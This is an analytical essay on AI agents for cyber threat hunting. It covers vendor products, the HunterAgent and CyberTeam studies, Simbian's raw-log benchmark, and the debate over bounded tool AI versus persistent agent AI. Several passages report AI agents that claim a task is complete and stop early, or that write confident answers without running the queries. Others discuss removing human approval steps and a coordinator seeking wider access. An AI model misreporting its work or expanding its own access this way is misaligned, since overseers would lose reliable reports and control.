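Dropzone released the product in July, as Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI turns threat hunting into a routine SOC operation* reports. It then had more than 270 packs of five to ten hunts each, and a pack took about one to two hours. The customer's team decides what to hunt. In March, Dropzone had offered to build a pack from any objective the customer described, but hunts based on the customer's own hypothesis are now planned for the second half of 2026. The feature closest to a hunter's own work was therefore missing at release. The company may have found it difficult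 or had other priorities.

Dropzone's estimate of how long a manual hunt takes also changed, from up to 40 hours in March to 10 to 20 hours in July. Buyers should not give much weight to claims about time saved until someone other than the vendor has measured it.

The July product fits the description of a bounded service fairly well. A person sets the goal, the connected tools limit what the agent can search, and each run ends. The agent can choose some of its own steps, but it mainly reads and reports, since Dropzone plans to add response actions later. However, it keeps a memory between runs of activity known to be harmless in a customer's network. This saves time, but if an intruder's activity were recorded as harmless, later hunts would skip it too.

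Dropzone has also described a way to automate the choice of hunt. In its March example, a second AI agent learns of a new software flaw on a Sunday night, writes a pack for it and passes it to the hunting agent, which finishes a report by Monday morning. Each agent does a limited job, though a chain of them might behave like one larger agent. The second agent responds to public news about attackers, so it would not learn of a recent change in the customer's own network that way.

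### A fixed workflow for language models

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the analysis itself into small parts. Its benchmark, CyberTeam, contains 30 tasks in four stages: identifying who is behind a threat, describing what they did, judging how serious it is and recommending a response. A language model completes the tasks with nine modules, which do jobs such as picking out names, extracting addresses, looking up documents and writing summaries. The model chooses which tasks to do at each stage, but each task has a set list of modules, and each task's output feeds the tasks that follow.

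Meng and colleagues compared this workflow with three ordinary ways of prompting the same models: showing the model a few solved examples, asking it to reason step by step, and asking it to explore several lines of reasoning and pick the best.

The workflow usually scored higher than the best ordinary prompt. On recommending a response playbook, a prepared plan for handling a type of attack, GPT-5.1 scored 92.7 with the modules and 90.5 with the prompt. On finding relevant security advisories, it scored 93.6 and 85.5. Lily, a much smaller model for cybersecurity, gained more on both tasks, rising from 51.6 to 67.2 on playbooks and from 49.5 to 73.4 on advisories. Lily's smaller size may explain why the guidance helped it more, although GPT-5.1 gained more than Lily on writing software patches. The paper's reporting is inconsistent in places. Its text says the model Grok scored over 90% on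 playbooks and over 92% on advisories, but its table lists 85.9 and 81.6.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work. When Meng and colleagues removed the module that looks up documents, GPT-5.1's playbook score fell from 92.7 to 61.9, far below the 90.5 it had reached by reasoning step by step without any modules. Removing one part of a pipeline can disrupt the rest, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work was useless. But access to the right documents seems to have mattered at least as much as the fixed workflow.

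CyberTeam covers very little of what hunters do. In the paper's main example, the model receives a written account of an incident that a SIEM had already flagged. Somebody has already found the infected machine, the malicious attachment and the hostile addresses, and worked out that the attacker stole passwords and moved to other machines. The model interprets this account and suggests what to do, but it never has to search a network's records for an intruder nobody has noticed. When three security analysts reviewed GPT-5.1's answers, they accepted 93.4% of its playbook recommendations but only 73.6% of its attempts to put the events of an attack in order, a task closer to a hunter's work.

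The comparison doesn't settle the choice between bounded tools and open-ended pursuit either. With either kind of prompting, the model read a report, answered and stopped, which is a bounded task. Meng and colleagues call ordinary prompting "open-ended reasoning" because nobody prescribes the steps, but they didn't test an agent that could keep querying a network until it found something.

### One program proposes and another checks

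*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an attack directly from logs after the attacker has erased some of the records. It starts from one suspicious event supplied by an alert system and tries to connect it to a second event, where the erased records have broken the trail between the two.

Suppose the intruder in the invented hunt had wiped the payroll server's event log after creating the task. The responders know the task existed and have found a new compressed file of salary data, but no record shows how the task led to the file. HunterAgent would work roughly as follows.

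1. The software gathers the events close to the first one and retrieves the eight most similar fragments from a library of known attacks. *In one fragment, a scheduled task starts a compression program.*
2. A language model proposes a missing event that fits a fragment. It fills in a form with fixed fields and cannot invent identifying details such as a process number. *It proposes that the task started a compression program under Tom's account.*
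3. A checker, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, discards any proposal that makes no technical sense. *It would reject a connection to a network port that cannot exist.*
4. The checker looks for the proposed event in a different set of records that the intruder did not erase. *The EDR software separately recorded the same program starting under the same account at the right moment.* The event now counts as verified.
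5. If the checker finds no match, the system may keep the event as an unconfirmed lead, but at a cost. The cost is higher if the event differs from known attacks or comes unusually long after the one before it. An effect that comes before its cause is ruled out altogether.
6. The system repeats these steps from the new event and keeps the six most promising chains. It stops when a chain reaches the second event or when every chain has exceeded the cost limit. In the latter case it reports that the evidence is insufficient.

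Verified events cost nothing. A chain with n unconfirmed events and a total cost of C survives only if

C ≤ B(1 + 0.25n)

To set B, Zhao and colleagues removed single records of harmless activity, had the system reconstruct them, and chose a value that covered 99% of the resulting costs. B was 3.7 for their own test network. If each unconfirmed event cost 2.5, a chain could contain two, because their total of 5.0 is below the limit of 5.55. A third would raise the total to 7.5 but the limit only to about 6.5, so the system would drop the chain.

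The researchers tested HunterAgent on three public data sets and one of their own, after removing or hiding 30% of the targeted records. One competitor was a free agent that used the same language model, GPT-4o, and equivalent search tools, but decided for itself when to search and what to accept as true. Another was KAIROS, an earlier system that learns what normal activity looks like and uses no language model. In another version of HunterAgent, the language model reviewed its own proposals in place of the fixed checker. The table shows averages over the four data sets, in per cent. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

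| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunterAgent | 81.7 | 91.0 | 86.1 |
| HunterAgent with the model reviewing itself | 76.8 | 65.7 | 70.8 |
| Free agent | 79.2 | 47.5 | 59.4 |
| KAIROS | 63.2 | 75.8 | 69.0 |

The free agent recovered almost as many of the true events as HunterAgent, but more than half of the events it reported were wrong. On Zhao and colleagues' own data, 61.5% of its chains contained something physically impossible, compared with 6.4% of HunterAgent's. The fixed checker therefore mostly improved precision. The language model mattered more for recall, which fell from 82.7% to 48.6% on the same data when they removed the model.

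These leads may be smaller today, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a free agent with a newer model might invent fewer events. Zhao and colleagues also had to adapt KAIROS from a different task, which probably lowered its score.

HunterAgent usually stopped when it lacked the evidence to continue. With 70% of the records missing from one public data set, it reported insufficient evidence in 95.7% of investigations. Its precision was still 84%, but its recall had dropped to 27.3%. It therefore missed most of the attack, although a responder can still see where the evidence ran out.

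The checker is only as reliable as the surviving records. When the researchers planted forged network records that matched false proposals, precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. If an intruder erases every relevant source, the system cannot verify anything.

Ngo worried that most of the difficulty and danger of divided work would end up in whatever coordinates the parts. HunterAgent's coordinator is a short search procedure with a cost limit, its language model answers one small question at a time, and neither needs a lasting goal. This is encouraging for bounded tools, but the coordinator is this simple only because somebody has already named the two events to connect. In the invented hunt, that would be like telling the hunter at the start that the warehouse desktop and the payroll server were part of the same intrusion.

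The checker also verifies only that an event happened, not that an intruder caused it. It would confirm Tom's harmless task on the print server as readily as the one on the payroll server. If it finds no matching record, the proposal stays undecided, because the record may have been erased. Splitting the work between a proposer and a checker therefore helps more with working out what happened between two known events than with finding out whether an intruder is in the network at all.

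### Letting a language model see only the suspicious part

*Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that uses a language model much later in the process. The framework collects network traffic in Splunk. An autoencoder, a program that learns to reproduce normal traffic, then scores each connection by how badly it fits the normal pattern. A second program, trained by trial and error on blocks of traffic, makes a first decision about what looks suspicious. The framework combines the two results into a priority and sends only high-priority connections to ChatGPT for interpretation. Further Splunk searches check the interpretation, and an analyst decides whether to block, allow or monitor the traffic.

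This order saves money, and Sahay and colleagues expect it to reduce invented answers because the model has less to read. They report that the framework identified suspicious and malicious traffic in a public benchmark and a simulated data set. Security teams can also adjust what the framework prioritizes.

In the Splunk framework, early filters determine which events reach the language model, so a thief's DNS queries might score too low to reach it if they look ordinary and number only a few an hour. The autoencoder also learns from traffic that its trainers believe to be harmless. If the thief was active during the training period, the autoencoder could learn to treat the theft as normal. In HunterAgent, by contrast, the model can propose an event that no filter has marked as odd.

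### What the tools leave to somebody else

Each tool starts from something that a person or another program has to supply.

| Tool | What somebody supplies | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stored query | A pattern | Matching records |
| Sigma-Hunter | A description of the attack, the log, the fields and sample values | A draft rule |
| Dropzone's hunt pack | The choice of pack | Investigated findings |
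| CyberTeam's workflow | A written account of a threat | An analysis and a suggested response |
| HunterAgent | Two events to connect | A chain of verified events and leads, or a report of insufficient evidence |
| Splunk framework | Examples of harmless traffic | Suspicious connections with an interpretation |

Such tools can now do much of the searching in a hunt. In the invented hunt, a pack for remotely created tasks could probably have carried out most of the steps that were fixed in advance or came from a known list.

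Software can also take hypotheses from ATT&CK or the news, but none of these evaluations tested whether a tool could find a promising one from a particular company's circumstances. A list of recent network changes might be enough to suggest good hypotheses, and a bounded tool could read such a list each morning.

Connecting clues is harder to hand over to a tool. HunterAgent is given its two events, and a hunt pack follows up the anomalies its own searches produce. A program could easily have matched the label server's missing task records with the later logon once somebody thought to compare them. Thinking of that comparison is hard because a network produces millions of pairs of facts, and almost none of them matter.

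Some answers, such as Tom's account of his Saturday night, are not in the logs. Dropzone's product reports gaps in a customer's records, but the customer has to close them.

The tools also don't measure how strongly a fruitless search suggests that no intruder is present. A hunt pack finishes when its steps are complete, and HunterAgent's cost limit stops it from guessing too much, but neither gives the probability that the search would have found an intruder who was there.

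The tests did not include the remaining work, so they do not show that it is beyond bounded tools. Testing how well AI can choose its own leads requires giving an agent raw logs without a workflow, a starting alert or a second event to aim for.

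## How well do AI agents hunt when given only raw logs?

In April 2026, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar of Simbian, a company that sells AI agents to security teams, published *Cyber Defense Benchmark*. They gave language models databases of raw Windows logs and told them to find the malicious events. The best model correctly flagged 3.8% of these events on average.

### How a run works

The attacks come from a public collection of logs that security researchers recorded while carrying out known attack methods. Chona and colleagues took 106 of these recorded procedures, which cover 86 of ATT&CK's sub-techniques (specific variants of a technique). A program arranges the recordings into campaigns, shifts their dates and disguises the names in them. Jacobs (2026) explains in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* that random machine names and addresses keep a model from relying on recordings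 it memorised in training. Each campaign becomes a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records.

The agent searches the database in SQL, a standard query language. The model chooses a query, reads the result and then chooses the next query. For example, it might list the programs that started only once, notice an odd one, and look up everything else the same account did that hour. When it decides an event is malicious, it submits the event's exact time as a "flag", and the test software checks the flag against an answer key.

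*Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the security conference Black Hat MEA, reports that each run was limited to 50 queries. The hunt was therefore bounded, although the agent chose its own steps. It could read only one database and could not change anything on a network.

Chona and colleagues say the agents got no guided questions or hints, although Black Hat MEA mentions a "threat briefing". The agents also had an advantage over a human hunter because there was certainly an attacker to find, so the test doesn't measure how often they would report an attacker on a clean network.

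Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 campaigns that contained all but one of the procedures: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. To pass, a model had to reach 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which they consider the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it on any. No run found every malicious event.

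### Why the same model scored both 4% and 46%

A week after the paper first appeared, Simbian's press release gave a very different number. It said that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 11 models and detected "an average of 46% of attack evidence per MITRE tactic". The six extra models included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*

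Black Hat MEA lists two results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the larger test, a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of flags found. Only the 4.49% can be compared directly with the paper's 3.8%, since both count individual events. The coverage score averages over tactics, so a tactic with four malicious events counts as much as one with a thousand.

Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 malicious events, of which 960 belong to one noisy tactic and the other 40 are spread evenly over ten more. An agent flags 20 of the 960 and two of the four in each of the others. It has found 40 events, or 4%, but its average over the 11 tactics is about 46% because it scored 50% on ten of them. Weighting every tactic equally probably explains most of the gap in the real results, though the coverage score may also count something larger than a single event, such as a whole attack procedure.

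Ambuj Kumar, Simbian's founder and chief executive and a co-author of the paper, has added to the confusion by giving two different figures for the best model. He told MSSP Alert that it scored only 4.49%. In The Indian Express's *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks*, he says it found 44 or 45 of every 100 flags, but the article itself gives the share of malicious events as 4% to 5%.

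The pass mark of 50% applied to each tactic separately, so a model could average 60% and still fail. MSSP Alert compares the 46% with this mark, which can make the result look like a near miss. Jacobs reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% on Resource Development, in which attackers obtain the tools and accounts they need, and 25% on Collection, in which they gather the data they want to steal.

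Neither figure measures how often the agent would have caught the intruder. A human hunter who found two malicious events in each of ten tactics would have called the incident responders long before listing a thousand timestamps. For a hunter, the most useful results would be the share of campaigns in which the agent flagged at least one malicious event and the number of harmless events it also flagged. An agent that raised one true flag among 200 false ones would be little help. The 3.8% matters more to the responders, who have to work out everything the intruder did.

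### Most of the malicious events never came into view

The Indian Express reports that Claude Opus 4.6 saw an average of 159 malicious events per run and flagged 113, or 71%. If those 113 were about 4.49% of the total, an average database held roughly 2,500 malicious events, and about 94% of the total never appeared in the model's query results. On these numbers, the model scored low mainly because it didn't look in enough places, and only to a small extent because it didn't recognise attacks it saw.

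The limits of the test explain part of this. According to the same article, an agent saw only ten records at a time. Fifty queries would show it 500 records, so even perfect queries would have revealed only a fifth of the malicious events. An agent could partly get around the limit, because SQL can count records or pack many timestamps into one line. But results under these limits are weak evidence of what the model could find with 5,000 queries.

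Claude Opus 4.6 also searched much better than chance. The Indian Express reports that 1% to 5% of the records in each database are malicious, so a random sample of 500 would contain between 5 and 25 malicious records, whereas the model saw 159. These calculations combine figures from two press accounts and are approximate, but the difference is too large to be explained by rounding.

### An answer key made from detection rules

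Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, the shareable detection rules that Sigma-Hunter was trained to write. A defender who ran the same rules over the same logs should therefore find nearly every event in the key, unless the disguised names stopped a rule from matching. That search would cost almost nothing, whereas a Claude Opus 4.6 run cost $17.98 on average.

A set of stored rules is therefore the obvious baseline, but the headline results compare language models only with one another. The rules would have a large advantage in recall because the test was built from them. Their precision might be poor, so a fair comparison would also count false matches.

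The key also limits what the test can show about hunting, because each event in it fits a rule that somebody has already written. A firm that had switched on all those rules would have received alerts for the events without any hunt. The test measures whether an agent can rediscover known signs of an attack without being given the rules, and an agent would get no credit for noticing a malicious event that no rule covers.

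Rediscovery is still useful when a firm has left a noisy rule switched off, as the invented firm did with remotely created tasks. The poor scores are also more surprising because Sigma rules are public, and many were probably in the models' training data. Even so, the models wrote too few good queries.

A defender could give the agent the stored rules as a tool. The rules would produce matches, and the agent would decide which to follow up. Nobody has reported how a model performs on the benchmark with that help.

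### Agents that stop too soon

Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2% of malicious events and often ended the investigation with queries left because they treated the task as complete. Black Hat MEA repeats this from Simbian's own account of the results.

More expensive runs found more events, but not in proportion to their cost. GPT-5 found 2.24% of the events at $1.07 per run, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% at $0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 found about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash at about 95 times the price.

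An attacker can tell more easily than a hunter when to stop. A program trying to steal an administrator's password can stop once it has the password. A hunting agent that has flagged 50 events cannot tell whether 50 or 2,500 remain, and the events it has found may look like the whole attack. In search theory terms, the agent behaves as if its searches were far more likely to reveal an intruder than they are.

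This is a weakness in the agent's judgement, and more time would not fix it. An agent that quits after 20 of its 50 queries would probably quit after 20 of 500. The fix has to come from outside the agent, and could be a separate program that rejects "finished" until the agent has run at least one search for each tactic, or until it has found the attacks that a red team planted. The program could also check the record of what the agent did. Elastic, which tests the models behind its own security products, checks whether a model ran a query and read the result, because a model can write a fluent and confident answer without doing either.

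Both checks are limited tasks that simple software can do, so early stopping is a reason to put a fixed procedure around the agent, not to give it a lasting goal. But the procedure can only require searches that somebody thought to list, and an agent that completes them may still stop before it finds something important.

### Simbian's interest in the result

Simbian sells the kind of software it says bare models lack. It argues in its press release that language models need a "harness", software that surrounds the model and guides its work. According to Black Hat MEA, this harness includes information about the organization's machines and users, reliable ways to retrieve data, a structured sequence of investigation, and checks that keep the agent testing hypotheses. Simbian has sold its own hunting agent since August, according to Help Net Security's *Simbian adds AI threat hunting agent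 to expand autonomous SecOps platform* (2026). The company says the agent forms hypotheses from a customer's circumstances and can search years of records.

A low score for unaided models helps the company advertise such a product. That doesn't make the score wrong, and Chona and colleagues offer the complete benchmark and the records of each hunt to anyone who asks. But the company chose the query limit, the pass mark and the simple loop in which the models worked, and each choice affects how badly the models appear to do.

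Kumar's claim about Simbian's own technology deserves much less confidence. He says in the press release that the company has reached "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments", but he gives no data and does not say what the accuracy refers to. On the benchmark's databases, where 1% to 5% of records are malicious, a program that called every record harmless would be 95% to 99% accurate. The claim also concerns security operations in general, which consist largely of alert triage. Simbian could support the claim by running its product on its own benchmark, but the press release includes no such score.

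### Tests that tell the agent where to start

Other researchers have tested AI on security logs, and some found much higher scores. Most of these tests begin later in an investigation, when somebody already knows there has been an attack.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested AI agents on Boss of the SOC, a public competition from Splunk. The competition includes logs of two attacks on a fictional company, one that defaced its website and one that encrypted its files, and 31 scored questions about them. The agents could search the logs in Splunk and look up suspicious addresses on the web. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and two versions of GPT-5.6 earned over 91%.

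An agent in this competition started from a known compromise and a specific question. For 23 of the 31 questions, it also received the context that earlier answers would have provided, and after each wrong answer it got a hint and lost points. Splunk published the data in 2017, so models may have seen the answers in training. When Kassianik and colleagues removed the tools, some models could still answer a substantial share of the questions. The 93.9% therefore overstates how well the model investigates.

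The results fit the idea that a good question removes much of the difficulty. They don't establish that agents investigate well and fail only at finding a starting point, because the two tests also differ in their models, hints, scoring and exposure in training.

Kassianik and colleagues also looked at how a larger budget affects performance. Models solved more offensive challenges when they could spend more, but on the Splunk questions, the strongest models nearly reached their best score within about 20 tool calls. Doubling the spending limit for a weaker model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. These questions are short and have definite answers, though, and a larger budget may help more in a search for an unknown intruder across a whole network.

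Models can misjudge an attack even when somebody has already collected the evidence for them. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) tested eight models on 216 small bundles of attack records. The models had to judge how far each attack had got, choosing among preparation, execution, result and insufficient evidence. In the paper's example, a web server's log shows a request to print the file that lists the machine's accounts, and a success code. These alone do not prove that the server ran the command, but an audit record of the command and a reply containing the file's contents would. The best model was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and some of the other models' correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

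*APTInvestBench* (2026) comes closer to a hunt. Its agents start from leads that may or may not point to a real attack, and must cite log records to support each part of their report. The benchmark has 370 cases and varies which logs are available. When the agents had only the records from individual machines, the share of the attackers' actions that they documented fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions they had documented before were no longer properly supported, even though the evidence was still in the logs. The overall drop was small because the agents also documented other actions they had previously missed, which nearly made up for the loss.

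This instability matters for null results, because an agent's measured chance of finding an intruder may not carry over to a network that keeps slightly different logs.

The remaining tests differ mainly in what they hand to the model.

- *SecRespond* (2026) starts from a known compromise. *The agent receives a frozen copy of a hacked cloud server's disk, in one of ten scenarios, and has to explain the intrusion and propose repairs.*
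- *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) asks questions about linked security records. *Each question gives the agent a starting point within a known incident.*
- GreyNoise, a security company, launched an index of 46 models in November 2026. *Each of its 145 problems sets a specific job, such as writing a detection rule or listing the evidence of an attack.*
- *HIDBench* (2026) starts from ordinary machine records with no alert or named victim. *Software first converts the records into a form that suits a language model, so the test is about recognising an intrusion more than about deciding where to search.*

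None of them repeats Simbian's experiment, in which an agent had to choose its own searches in raw logs. The result most directly relevant to autonomous hunting therefore comes from a single company with a product to sell.

### How far the April result still holds

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Cyber Defense Benchmark with later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the 3.8% result applies only to the models of April 2026, tested under one set of limits.

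Progress on the attacking side suggests that the figure could soon be out of date. The UK AI Security Institute built a hardened simulated company network and told models to take control of part of it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and combined what they learned from different systems, all skills that threat hunters also use. A median run by GPT-6 Astra lasted 42.6 hours, so at least one model can keep working on a hard problem for far longer than 50 queries take. But the models had a single, clearly defined target and no security team watching them, so their success is not evidence that they can decide where to look for an intruder or when to stop looking.

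### What the failure favours

The April result doesn't show whether open-ended pursuit or bounded tools work better, because every model worked within the same limits. Stored rules would probably have found more of the events in the key, which supports using limited tools for behaviour that someone has already described. The models also stopped early, so an agent's work needs an outside check. In SecLog-Bench, models misread the evidence, a separate problem that better models might solve but a longer hunt would not.

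Testers could also use Simbian's databases to compare one continuous agent directly with a series of short runs. The continuous agent would get 650 queries, and the short runs would be 13 hunts of 50 queries each, one for each tactic. The testers would add some clean databases and some attacks that no published rule matches, and run the stored rules alone as a third method.

Even that test would leave out intruders who notice the search and change course, as they can in a real hunt. All these benchmarks use recordings, reconstructions or frozen disks, so the attack is over before the agent runs its first query.

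## Does an intruder who adapts make persistent pursuit necessary?

Unlike a recorded attack, a live intruder can react to a search. An intruder reading the administrators' email may learn that a hunt on the payroll server starts on Monday and avoid that server all week. Some people conclude from this that a hunt needs a pursuer as persistent as the intruder. Their argument has four premises.

1. Nobody can list in advance everything an intruder might do.
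2. The best next query depends on the answers to earlier ones.
3. Intruders learn which queries defenders run, and avoid them.
4. Intrusions last longer than any single hunt.

The conclusion is that hunting needs an agent that keeps pursuing the intruder for as long as that takes.

Each premise is at least partly true, but the conclusion also depends on assuming that a set of limited tools passing work to one another could not provide the necessary invention, flexibility and memory. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

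### Behaviour that nobody has listed

Living off the land is the best support for the claim that defenders cannot list an intruder's behaviour. CISA (2024) and its partner agencies explain why it works so well. Defenders often recognise a malicious program by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but a Windows administration tool has a trusted hash and a valid digital signature whoever uses it. EDR vendors may assume such tools are safe, and administrators who fear EDR will block their work ask for exceptions.

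The guide also gives evidence that the list is only part of the problem. CISA's red teams use publicly known methods of living off the land against federal agencies. These methods are already on everybody's list, but the defenders rarely notice them because they cannot distinguish the activity from ordinary administration.

One remedy is to list normal behaviour instead. The agencies recommend that defenders keep an up-to-date baseline of what users, administrators and applications usually do, and have software compare every log with it. A firm that knows which accounts start remote-administration tools, and from which machines, can flag any other use without guessing an intruder's plans. Baselines take work because vulnerability scanners and other automatic systems do suspicious-looking things all day, and somebody has to label these records so that they don't overwhelm analysts. An intruder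 can also learn what is normal and imitate it. The agencies concede that there is no foolproof way to detect living off the land.

Baselines won't suggest every hypothesis, so a person still has to propose new ones, or a separate program could read threat reports and a list of recent network changes, propose one hypothesis and stop. Lee and Bianco were arguing against full automation, but their emphasis on human hypotheses fits bounded tools quite well, since a person could supply the hypothesis and a machine could do the searching.

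This division works less well when the idea comes up in the middle of a hunt, as the search of the label server did. A separate program would have to reread the case file after every run, in case the new results suggested another hypothesis.

### What an intruder can change cheaply

Whether intruders can avoid known queries depends on what the queries look for. Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, which dates from 2013 according to SecurityWeek, ranks the things a defender can detect by how much trouble the detection causes the attacker. From bottom to top, the levels are:

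- Hash values. *The thief changes one character in a program and gets a new hash.*
- IP addresses. *The thief rents another server.*
- Domain names. *The thief registers a new name and waits for it to work.*
- Traces on machines and networks. *The thief has to work out which file name or setting gave the program away, and alter it.*
- Tools. *The thief has to find or write another program and learn to use it.*
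- Tactics, techniques and procedures. *The thief has to learn a different way of working.*

In a set of slides, Bianco (2014) describes an attacker who puts stolen files into encrypted archives before sending them out. The archives are 650,000 bytes each, one is called "vacation_photos", and the password is "qwerty". The attacker could change the name, the password and probably the size in seconds. But the attacker was trained to collect data in encrypted archives on one machine, and Bianco thinks retraining is probably the hardest change to make even once. If defenders keep forcing attackers to retrain, they may decide that the target isn't worth the effort.

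The pyramid therefore supports the claim that intruders avoid known queries, but only for the lower levels. The joint guide gives the example of ntdsutil, a Windows tool that intruders can use to copy the database of a network's account names and scrambled passwords. A rule that matches the words "activate instance ntds" will miss an intruder who types the equivalent "ac i ntds". But both versions copy the database, so a rule that detects the copying itself would catch either one. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense released in 2023 for writing detections that are hard to evade in this way.

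Rules near the top of the pyramid match more harmless activity than a search for one hash, because administrators copy the password database for backups and ordinary staff make encrypted archives. The pyramid is also based on experience, not on measurements of how hard each change is for an attacker. An intelligence service with a large budget might retrain its staff where a criminal gang would give up. Bianco was writing about human attackers, and an AI system that could switch between methods in minutes would make the upper levels much easier to change.

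Some traces follow from the intruder's aim, whatever the method. Anyone who wants to read messages on a mail server has to open them there, and if the server records every opening, an intruder can't avoid leaving a record by adapting. A scheduler with no goal of its own can also run the defenders' queries at random times, so that an intruder can't avoid them by waiting.

### Following a trail, and keeping it

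The second premise is true, and it rules out a fixed script for many hunts. Suppose an intruder has passed through five of a firm's 1,000 machines. Each machine records only where the last connection came from, and a hunter has to examine each one separately. Starting from the last machine the intruder reached, she can trace the route back with five examinations. A list written beforehand would have to include all 1,000 machines to guarantee that it covered the route.

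But a hunter who can choose her steps also needs only a small budget. If it runs out at the fourth machine, whoever continues the hunt needs to know how far she got.

That makes the case record important, especially when an intrusion lasts months. Investigations in large organisations can take several months, according to CISA's joint guide, while the intruder's access keeps growing. If a firm deletes logs after 30 days, each run has to save the entries that may matter later, because the next run cannot look them up. It should also save the reasons for dismissing an event, which the OpenText hunters often left out of their notes. A person with a good memory may recall something that seemed too trivial to write down. A continuous AI agent would have less of this advantage, since it also has to decide what to keep once its records outgrow what the model can read at once.

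### When the parts add up to an agent

Suppose a firm adopts all these remedies. One program proposes a hypothesis each morning, another hunts for two hours, a case file preserves the results, and a scheduler with no stopping condition starts the next round. To an intruder, this would be much like facing one persistent hunter, so a defender of the necessity argument can say the firm has built an agent out of services.

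Drexler concedes that this can happen, but a lot depends on what picks the next assignment. If the scheduler works through a list, it is no harder to cancel than a nightly query. But if a coordinator picks whatever would most improve the chance of catching the intruder, and can give the next hunt access to the engineers' files, it has the kind of lasting goal that Drexler wanted to avoid.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people will still prefer Agent AIs, which act for themselves, to Tool AIs, which supply information and leave people to act on it. He expects agents to win because they are faster and more intelligent.

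He argues that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If human supervision takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Suppose each round of a hunt takes one hour, and a manager then takes eight hours to approve the next. A faster program can save at most one of those nine hours, while removing the approval step saves eight.

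How much those hours matter depends on the intruder. Ten approvals of eight hours each add less than four days, a small part of a 300-day intrusion. Against the fastest criminals, any hunt would be too slow even without approvals. Gwern also warns that human supervisors lose their skills and start approving whatever the machine suggests. In chess matches between teams that combined people and programs, he writes, the humans' mistakes were increasingly deciding games by about 2007. A manager who approves every request for wider access would delay the hunt and give the firm little protection.

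The argument from intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to look at. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent never has to do worse than a tool and can do better whenever acting helps, since an agent that declines to act is reduced to a tool.

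Gwern says the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful, but hunting supplies few confirmed intrusions to learn from. In Simbian's benchmark, some models also stopped early even though they could have continued.

Many of Gwern's examples are also systems that choose their steps within a job that ends, such as the medical trial and programs that spend longer on the hard parts of a problem "within a given computational budget". These examples are strong evidence against relying on nightly queries alone, but not against an adaptive hunter limited to 200 queries. Such a hunter is a service in Drexler's sense, although it is more than a tool in Gwern's. Gwern lists Drexler's report as a contrary view, in which narrow systems win economically despite the benefits of agency.

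The proof extends to limits in general. A perfectly sensible hunter with no limits could always act as if it had some, so removing them could not make it worse at finding intruders. This shows that an unlimited hunter might have an advantage, but not that hunting requires an unlimited hunter. The proof doesn't establish how large the advantage would be, or account for the damage an imperfect hunter could do without limits.

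Real intrusions give some idea of where persistence matters. The intruders behind the Volt Typhoon campaign, the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's customers and the break-in at FireEye were patient and skilled, and most of their victims failed to notice them.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. When Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, it said the hackers had been active since mid-2021 (Fortune, 2023). Less than a year later, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) described signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its victims include energy, water, transport and communications companies. CISA and other US agencies believe the group is preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

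The group closely resembles the intruder assumed in the necessity argument. Its members study a victim's staff, security and usual working patterns before they break in. They use the victim's own tools and accounts, delete selected logs and do very little once they have secure access. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to keep from triggering alerts about unusual activity.

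Yet they typically follow the same pattern at each victim, adapting the details. They get in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device, obtain an administrator's password, move to a domain controller (a server that manages the network's accounts) and copy the password database. Then they look for a way into the systems that run physical equipment. CISA published this pattern so that other organisations could hunt for it, and a defender can turn much of it into a hunt pack. But the pattern was available only because investigators had studied earlier victims.

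A long stay also gives defenders more than one chance to detect the hackers, who return for fresh passwords. At one victim, they probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years. If a stored query had an independent 50% chance of catching each theft, it would have an 87.5% chance of catching at least one. If the servers weren't recording the activity, the query would miss all three.

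One victim, the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, began its search after a call from the FBI. The Record reports that the FBI phoned the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, on a Friday afternoon just before Thanksgiving 2023, and that agents arrived with CISA staff the following Monday. According to CyberInsider, the intruders had been inside since February and stayed for more than 300 days, of which the weekend's delay was about 1%.

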